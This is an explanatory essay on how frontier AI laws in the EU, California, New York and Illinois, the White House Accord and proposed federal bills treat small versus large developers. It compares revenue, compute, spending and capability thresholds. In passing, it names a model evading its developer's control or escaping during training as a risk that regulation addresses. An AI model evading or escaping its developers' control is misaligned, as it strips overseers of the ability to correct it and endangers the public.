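Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that these laws apply to any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in practice includes every major developer in the world. A smaller French or Chinese lab would therefore have the same duties as a Californian one, though a state might find them harder to enforce abroad.

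### The EU's rules for models

The EU's AI Act classifies models rather than companies. Article 53 requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of these requirements unless their model has systemic risk, which the Act defines mainly by capability and reach.

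The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that level, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

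Article 55 adds the duties that matter most for catastrophic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. These duties are the same for a lab with $5 million in revenue as for one with $50 billion. The three American states leave precautions of this kind to large developers' own frameworks.

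A developer's size affects how it shows that it has complied with the EU AI Act. Most developers do this through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that explains how to meet the Act's requirements. The Code provides for simpler compliance by small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups. They may not have to do all the reporting that larger companies do, but they must still assess and reduce the risks of their models. The EU usually defines these companies as having fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets.

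The Code is also stricter about stolen weights than the American laws are. A developer that signs it agrees to file an initial report on any serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on promises instead of legislation. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI).

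*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved. The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

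The Accord had no deadlines until December. The six companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

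These promises are a considerable change on paper for SpaceX, since in July the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at SpaceX's AI division. They also commit the six companies to outside audits a year before Illinois will require them. But the Accord has no penalty for a company that hires a weak auditor or doesn't hire an auditor at all.

A company can also decline to sign the Accord, and no smaller frontier lab signed it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The article also cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the Accord, so one of the companies that promised to follow the rules apparently helped write them.

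### Enforcement at the end of 2026

Only California's law and the EU's were in force in early December 2026. Under California's law, SB 53, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders don't yet know how many the state has received. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of the reports by January 1, 2027, while New York's and Illinois's first summaries aren't due until 2028 and 2029.

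New York cannot enforce its requirements before January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's law has the same starting date, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model's sale, and impose fines. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

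The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion. For one with $50 million, 3% is only $1.5 million, so the €15 million maximum applies, roughly a third of its revenue. Fines must be proportionate, so the Commission might never fine a small lab that much. But the EU can fine a small lab heavily for a failure that carries no civil penalty under SB 53.

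### A start-up with a very large model

A hypothetical start-up has $50 million in annual revenue, 150 employees and no affiliates. It trains a closed model with 3×10^26 FLOP and sells access to it in the EU and all three states. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, training would take about three months on 100,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $417 million, more than eight times the company's annual revenue, so investors must have paid for most of it.

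Under the three states' definitions, the start-up becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model. The table assumes that all requirements due in 2027 and 2028 have taken effect.

| Regime | Does it apply? | What the start-up must do | What it can avoid | Maximum fine for failing to report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, lower tier | Publish basic facts, report incidents within 15 days, avoid misleading statements, protect whistleblowers | Safety framework, published risk assessments | None under SB 53 |
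| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, lower tier | Publish basic facts, report incidents within 72 hours, avoid misleading statements | Safety framework, published risk assessments, registration | None under RAISE |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, lower tier | The same as in New York, and protect whistleblowers | Safety framework, published risk assessments, registration, annual audit | None under SB 315 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in full | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights, and meet the basic duties for every general-purpose model | Some reporting, if it signs the Code of Practice and counts as a small or medium-sized company | €15 million |
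| White House Accord | No | Nothing | Safety team, outside auditor, board committee | None |

The start-up could obey all three state laws without ever testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons. To sell the model in Europe, it would have to assess that risk. Many companies would do the assessment once and use it everywhere, so the EU's rules may protect Americans too. But the start-up could decide not to sell in Europe, at least at first, and then nothing in the table would require the test.

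If a company with $1 billion in revenue bought the start-up, the start-up would move into the states' upper tier, even if its model and staff stayed the same. If the start-up instead trained an equally capable model with 9×10^25 FLOP, none of the three state laws would apply to it, but the EU's would apply in full. The start-up's $417 million training cost would have put it well over the $100 million threshold in New York's original bill.

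### Where real developers fall

SpaceX's AI division is in the upper tier, since Grok 4 was well above the compute threshold and the division earned more than $500 million from advertising alone in one quarter. The company critics most often accuse of neglecting safety therefore gets no exemption for small size. California and New York require it to have a framework, Illinois will require it to have an auditor from 2028, and it has signed the Accord.

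OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also have far more than $500 million in revenue and train frontier models, so they are almost certainly in the same tier. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the Accord, would join them if they trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

Z.ai falls below the revenue threshold for 2026 because its 2025 revenue was $105 million. Its position in 2027 will depend on its 2026 revenue. It has duties in the three states only if it has also passed the compute threshold, which is harder for outsiders to determine.

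DeepSeek shows how a well-known developer can stay below that threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each parameter in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

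This amount of compute is about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. DeepSeek's newer models may have used much more. If one of them exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the company's tier would also depend on its revenue, which would include that of the hedge fund it grew out of if the same person controlled both.

Epoch AI estimated that Mistral used about 2×10^25 FLOP to train Large 2, its 2024 model. That is enough for the EU to presume that the model poses systemic risk, but only a fifth of the threshold in the three states' laws. Mistral was among the first companies to sign the EU's Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign.

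It is hard to name a developer that is definitely in the states' lower tier, with a model above 10^26 FLOP and less than $500 million in revenue. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so any count of models above 10^26 FLOP relies on estimates, including Epoch AI's forecast of about 30 by the start of 2027. Most of these models probably come from the few companies that can easily afford them, since even a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million at $2 per chip per hour.

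Safe Superintelligence is the most plausible candidate, because it has plenty of investors' money and no product. If it has started a large enough training run, it must already report critical safety incidents to California and protect its whistleblowers. But it doesn't have to publish basic facts about a model until it makes the model available to someone outside the company, and most of the EU's duties apply only once a lab places a model on the European market. An unreleased model could become very capable before any of these laws required the lab to tell the public about it.

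## Should every frontier lab face the same rules?

A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a model as dangerous as one from a lab with $50 billion, yet the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require much less of the start-up. Some critics think every frontier developer should have the same duties. Others would still spare small companies but want a better trigger than revenue. (A trigger is whatever fact about a developer or its model decides whether a rule applies.)

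### The case against a revenue exemption

*More on SB 53*, an essay published in the newsletter Out of Control shortly before California passed the law, argues that a developer's revenue is irrelevant if legislators are worried about what its model can do. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The author thinks the risks are small and that SB 53 costs more than it is worth for companies of every size, so he is not asking for more regulation. He objects that the revenue exemption makes little sense in a law meant to reduce risk.

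His reasoning applies more to duties such as testing a model and securing its weights than to monitoring users for emotional dependence, which matters less at a lab with few customers. A legislature could require testing and security from every frontier developer and impose the duties related to widespread use only on developers with many users.

A revenue threshold can also distort how companies grow, as in the essay's example of France's fifty-employee threshold. Suppose that complying with the upper tier of SB 53 costs $5 million a year (an invented figure) and that a lab keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns. A lab with just under $500 million in revenue would be better off staying below the threshold unless it could reach about $525 million. This probably matters little for a frontier lab that expects its revenue to double within a year.

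The essay's more serious point is that large companies can outsource the regulated activity to smaller, exempt ones. For example, a bank could pay a start-up to train a frontier model for it. The bank's revenue would not count towards the start-up's, because a customer is not an affiliate.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, cautioned against thresholds based on generic measures of a developer's size because small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek had shown. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had fairly few employees. Three months later, California enacted a law with a threshold based on company-wide revenue.

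The advisers left room for some exemptions. They recommended matching the threshold to the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to protect start-ups could use revenue or staff numbers, while one meant to prevent misuse could use test results. SB 53 has both aims, and when they conflict because a start-up has a dangerous model, the law favours protecting the start-up.

### Compliance costs and new competitors

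The main argument for lighter rules is that fixed costs burden small companies most, so regulation can protect established labs from competition. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who formerly advised the Trump administration on AI, made this argument on November 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Anthropic, which wants more regulation, partly agrees. In its safety policy, it recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must analyse their risks, and that these bodies try to spare smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden". It doesn't specify how small a developer must be or which burdens are unnecessary.

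This argument rarely includes a cost estimate. *More on SB 53* calls compliance programmes expensive but gives no figure, and the available estimates cover only parts of the work, such as METR's $400,000 in computing credits for its Hugging Face investigation and OpenAI's figure of about 20% extra computing power for monitoring. The computing power needed for monitoring scales with a lab's activity, so it burdens a small lab less than a fixed cost would. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate in the billions of dollars over ten years for mandatory reports of cyber incidents, but this is what a US government agency would spend to run the system.

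Suppose again that a law costs each developer a fixed $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a start-up with $50 million in revenue, compared with 0.01% for a lab with $50 billion. But if the start-up has paid $417 million for a training run, $5 million is only 1.2% of what it spent on that run. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the smallest covered run would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip per hour, so the law would add at most 3.6%. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the smallest covered run would cost about $14 million, and the law would add 36%. The danger to new competitors therefore depends heavily on where legislators set the compute threshold.

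Delays for testing could cost a start-up more than the paperwork. Renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs about $146 million a month, so a start-up that had to leave them idle during two months of testing would lose about $292 million. It could avoid most of this loss by using the chips for other research. A rule that forbade further training until the tests were finished would be much harder on a start-up that needs its investors to keep funding it.

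Bommasani and colleagues also point out that companies already produce much of the information that disclosure rules require, so publishing it adds little cost. A lab that has never tested its model for dangerous capabilities would have to start, and it would pay the most to comply, but mainly for safety work that more careful competitors already pay for.

Another argument for lighter rules is that few officials have the expertise to examine a frontier lab. A regulator with 60 examiners could assign 12 to each of five leading labs, but only two to each of 30 developers. Applying the same rules to a small lab could therefore make the public less safe if it drew examiners away from a more dangerous lab.

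### A trigger based on research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies according to what they spend on developing AI. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they suggest that legislators could instead count spending on computing power alone. (Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after helping to write the paper.)

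Critics argue that compute thresholds can miss capable models and are hard to define. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding even though its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. Legislators would also have to decide what counts as training compute. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point. It may also use a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then train a new model that falls below the threshold. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could be regulated in one state and exempt in another.

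Some dangers also come from the company as a whole. A lab could fail to protect an important algorithm from foreign spies, or run hundreds of small models together when none of them is large enough for the law to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later, so regulating one product at a time makes more sense for medicines.

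A law could avoid proxies such as compute by covering any model with dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. A lab that never tested whether its model could help make a biological weapon would have no evidence that the law applied.

A high spending threshold would exempt most small firms, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count as an advantage. It would leave start-ups free to experiment and let officials concentrate on a few companies. Ball has pointed out that Safe Superintelligence spends large sums on research while selling nothing, and that the public has an obvious interest in how the company handles the risks. Unlike a revenue threshold, a spending threshold would cover it once its research budget was large enough.

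Companies might try to stay below the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this, such as banking's tests of common control. Few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier, so an attempt to split one up would also be easy to notice.

A bigger problem with the spending trigger is that it might exempt a competitor that copied the leaders' methods and trained a similar model for less than $1 billion. Critics worry most about such labs when they also skimp on safety.

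Ball and Ramakrishnan also acknowledge that a law for the biggest spenders would not cover models well behind the frontier, which might one day help large numbers of people make biological weapons. A second set of rules could work if only a few companies made such models. If many did, governments might consider restricting who could possess or use them, which would threaten personal liberty. They admit they have no very good answer.

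### A definition that moves with the frontier

In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado proposes a trigger based on what models can do. The article recommends that Congress direct CAISI to write and regularly update a definition of frontier models, in consultation with the private sector. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would instead copy the 10^26 FLOP threshold from state law.

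Maldonado objects that a fixed threshold will cover too many models, as more pass it each year, and will still miss some that it should cover. A developer can use distillation or pruning (removing less important parts of a model) to make a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's ability. Two equally capable models could then be subject to different legal requirements.

A definition that tracks the leaders also has a weakness, because a model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. If the rules covered only models within three months of the best, they would stop covering a model that could help design a pathogen once the leaders were further ahead, even if the leaders guarded their models and its developer did not. Maldonado wants the definition to depend on capabilities relevant to severe harm, so CAISI could also cover any model with specified dangerous abilities, such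 as building working exploits without human help. But the number of covered developers would then grow as those abilities spread, and Maldonado wants to keep that number small.

Capability is also hard to measure early enough. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can evaluate a model only after developing it. Rules triggered by test results would apply too late if a model escaped during training. Bommasani and colleagues treat compute thresholds mainly as a first filter, as does *Beyond Training*.

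### Four triggers and four developers

The table applies each trigger separately to four developers, using invented figures. The revenue and compute thresholds come from American state law, and the spending threshold comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text. The three-month limit is only an example, since Maldonado leaves the details to CAISI.

| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Research spending above $1 billion a year | Within three months of the best model |
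|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | Covered ($50 billion) | Covered (5×10^26) | Covered ($10 billion) | Covered (has the best model) |
| Frontier start-up without revenue | Exempt ($0) | Covered (3×10^26) | Covered ($1.5 billion) | Covered (one month behind) |
| Large company with a modest model | Covered ($20 billion) | Exempt (2×10^25) | Exempt ($300 million) | Exempt (two years behind) |
| Open-weight developer | Exempt ($200 million) | Exempt (6×10^25) | Exempt ($600 million) | Exempt (six months behind) |

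A revenue threshold gives the strangest results, because it covers the company with the modest model and exempts the start-up that has nearly caught up with the leader. The upper tier of the state laws applies only to companies with both high revenue and high compute, so it covers just the leading lab.

Among the four developers, the other three triggers all apply to the same ones, but this would change if the start-up were more efficient. If it copied other labs' methods and spent only $800 million, the spending trigger would no longer apply to it. If better training methods also reduced its largest run to 9×10^25 FLOP, the compute trigger would no longer apply either. The capability trigger would still apply, because the start-up's model would be just as capable.

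The open-weight developer is exempt in every column, which is a problem because a model six months behind the frontier can still add risk. GLM-5.3 was about that far behind in hacking, yet it gave attackers abilities that the leading labs had withheld from them. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover this developer, but it would also cover the large company with the modest model. Lawmakers could instead extend the capability limit to a year behind the frontier for open-weight models.

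Regulators must also be able to check whether a developer has crossed the threshold. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, but only after the year has ended. Outsiders can't easily check training compute unless the company that owns the chips cooperates, and research spending depends on which salaries and experiments count as AI research. Bommasani and colleagues warn against letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies, citing an earlier AI policy in New York under which such discretion may have led to widespread non-compliance.

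### Shared testing, liability and insurance

Governments could also reduce the cost of safety work instead of exempting small labs from it. Suppose a facility for testing dangerous capabilities costs $20 million a year to run, plus $1 million per model tested. Ten labs with one model each would pay $21 million apiece if they built their own facilities, but $3 million apiece if they shared one. A government could reduce the smaller labs' share further by charging according to revenue. A shared facility wouldn't help with work that each lab has to do itself, such as protecting its weights and monitoring its staff's use of its models.

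Liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause, would require less work from regulators. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models. The EU's new strict liability rules start on December 9, 2026. Under strict liability, someone harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent.

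In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell explained why liability works badly for companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a company has assets *A* and could cause harm *H*. The most it can lose is the smaller of the two. If a precaution costs *c* and reduces the probability of the harm by *d*, the company saves money by taking it only if

*d* × min(*A*, *H*) > *c*

For example, a precaution might cost $30 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an average of $50 million in harm each year, so it is worth taking. A lab that could pay the full $10 billion would save $50 million a year in expected damages and would take the precaution, but a lab with only $200 million to lose would save just $1 million and would not. Any lab with less than $6 billion to lose has too little reason to pay for the precaution.

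This weakens the case for exempting small companies, since liability has the least effect on labs with the least to lose. But a company with little revenue can still have a lot to lose. Z.ai's shareholders, for example, could lose most of its $65 billion market value in a disaster, even if the victims could never collect it. No lab could pay for a catastrophe that caused trillions of dollars in damage, so liability alone is too weak even for the leading labs.

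Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. If every frontier lab had to insure itself for $10 billion, an insurer would need to charge at least $100 million a year for a 1% chance of paying out, or $50 million for a 0.5% chance. The $30 million precaution in the example would then save even the poorest lab $50 million in premiums. However, this works only if the insurer can tell careful labs from careless ones, which is difficult with so little data on AI disasters. Even the lower premium would also equal the hypothetical start-up's entire annual revenue.

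### The federal proposals of 2026

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation. The plan would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI describes these as "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers", but the plan has no revenue threshold, so it would also cover the frontier start-up in the table. The spending test would currently exempt few developers that pass the compute test, because a 10^26 FLOP training run costs more than $100 million unless chips rent for less than about $1.44 an hour.

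Every covered developer would need a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards. Government examiners would test its models, including those it uses only in-house, and inspect its safety practices, roughly as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Each developer would also report quarterly on how far AI had automated its research. In an emergency, the government could immediately halt training or use of a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

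ARI expects compute to become a worse measure as training methods improve. Its plan therefore requires the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Until the definition changed, the law would exempt an open-weight developer below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, however dangerous its model was.

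Anthropic had been promoting a different bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a confidential draft that Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results.

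Some critics said Anthropic's draft bill would cover too many companies, while others said it was too weak. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and that Sacks expected it to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the competing FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

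Both criticisms suggest regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. Both could be right, because a bill could impose high costs on small competitors and still give the government too little power over the leaders. Sacks's objection to the threshold has some force if the full duties would begin there. He says that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models. Even at one-fiftieth, the ratio for Grok 4, many developers that aren't close to the frontier could cross the threshold.

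At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier development. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the rules would apply to all frontier AI companies and reports that they had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

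The essay addresses some of the criticism of the earlier draft. That draft would have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now writes that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also rejects the idea that obeying the new rules should protect a company from liability. ARI agrees on liability and would let states set stricter rules.

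Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has outside evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring both would cost it little extra, while a competitor with neither would have to pay much more. But any careful company that asked for common rules would have the same advantage, so this doesn't show that Amodei is insincere.

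The speed limit is harder to explain as an attempt to hold back small competitors. It would mainly restrict labs whose models are good enough to build better ones, including Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. A limit that covered only the most advanced labs would give those behind them more time to catch up, but one that also slowed the labs behind could help preserve Anthropic's lead. Congress would therefore need to check which developers the limit covered before deciding whether it favoured Anthropic.

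### Developers outside the regulator's reach

A government that set rules for every frontier lab still could not bind every lab in the world. It can require a foreign company to follow its rules before selling to its citizens, as the EU does, but the company can decide not to sell there. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because people can download copies from other countries and share them after the developer withdraws the original.

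Foreign open-weight models can limit how much a country gains by regulating its own small labs. If attackers can already get equivalent help from such a model, strict safeguards against misuse at a small American lab would do little to stop them, and might send some of the lab's customers to the foreign model. Security and containment rules could still prevent an accident inside the lab.

Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the evidence they require from developers, so that they don't compete by lowering standards. Until the rules are harmonised, it recommends that labs make their security strong enough to resist the most capable attackers outside any credible system of regulation. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export restrictions, and welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline between the two countries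 for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't require a careless lab in either country to test its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that restrictions on possessing or using powerful models would work for long without close international cooperation. If dangerous capabilities become widespread, they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from attack, partly by using frontier models for defence. A well-defended power grid is harder to attack with any model, including one from a lab outside regulators' reach.
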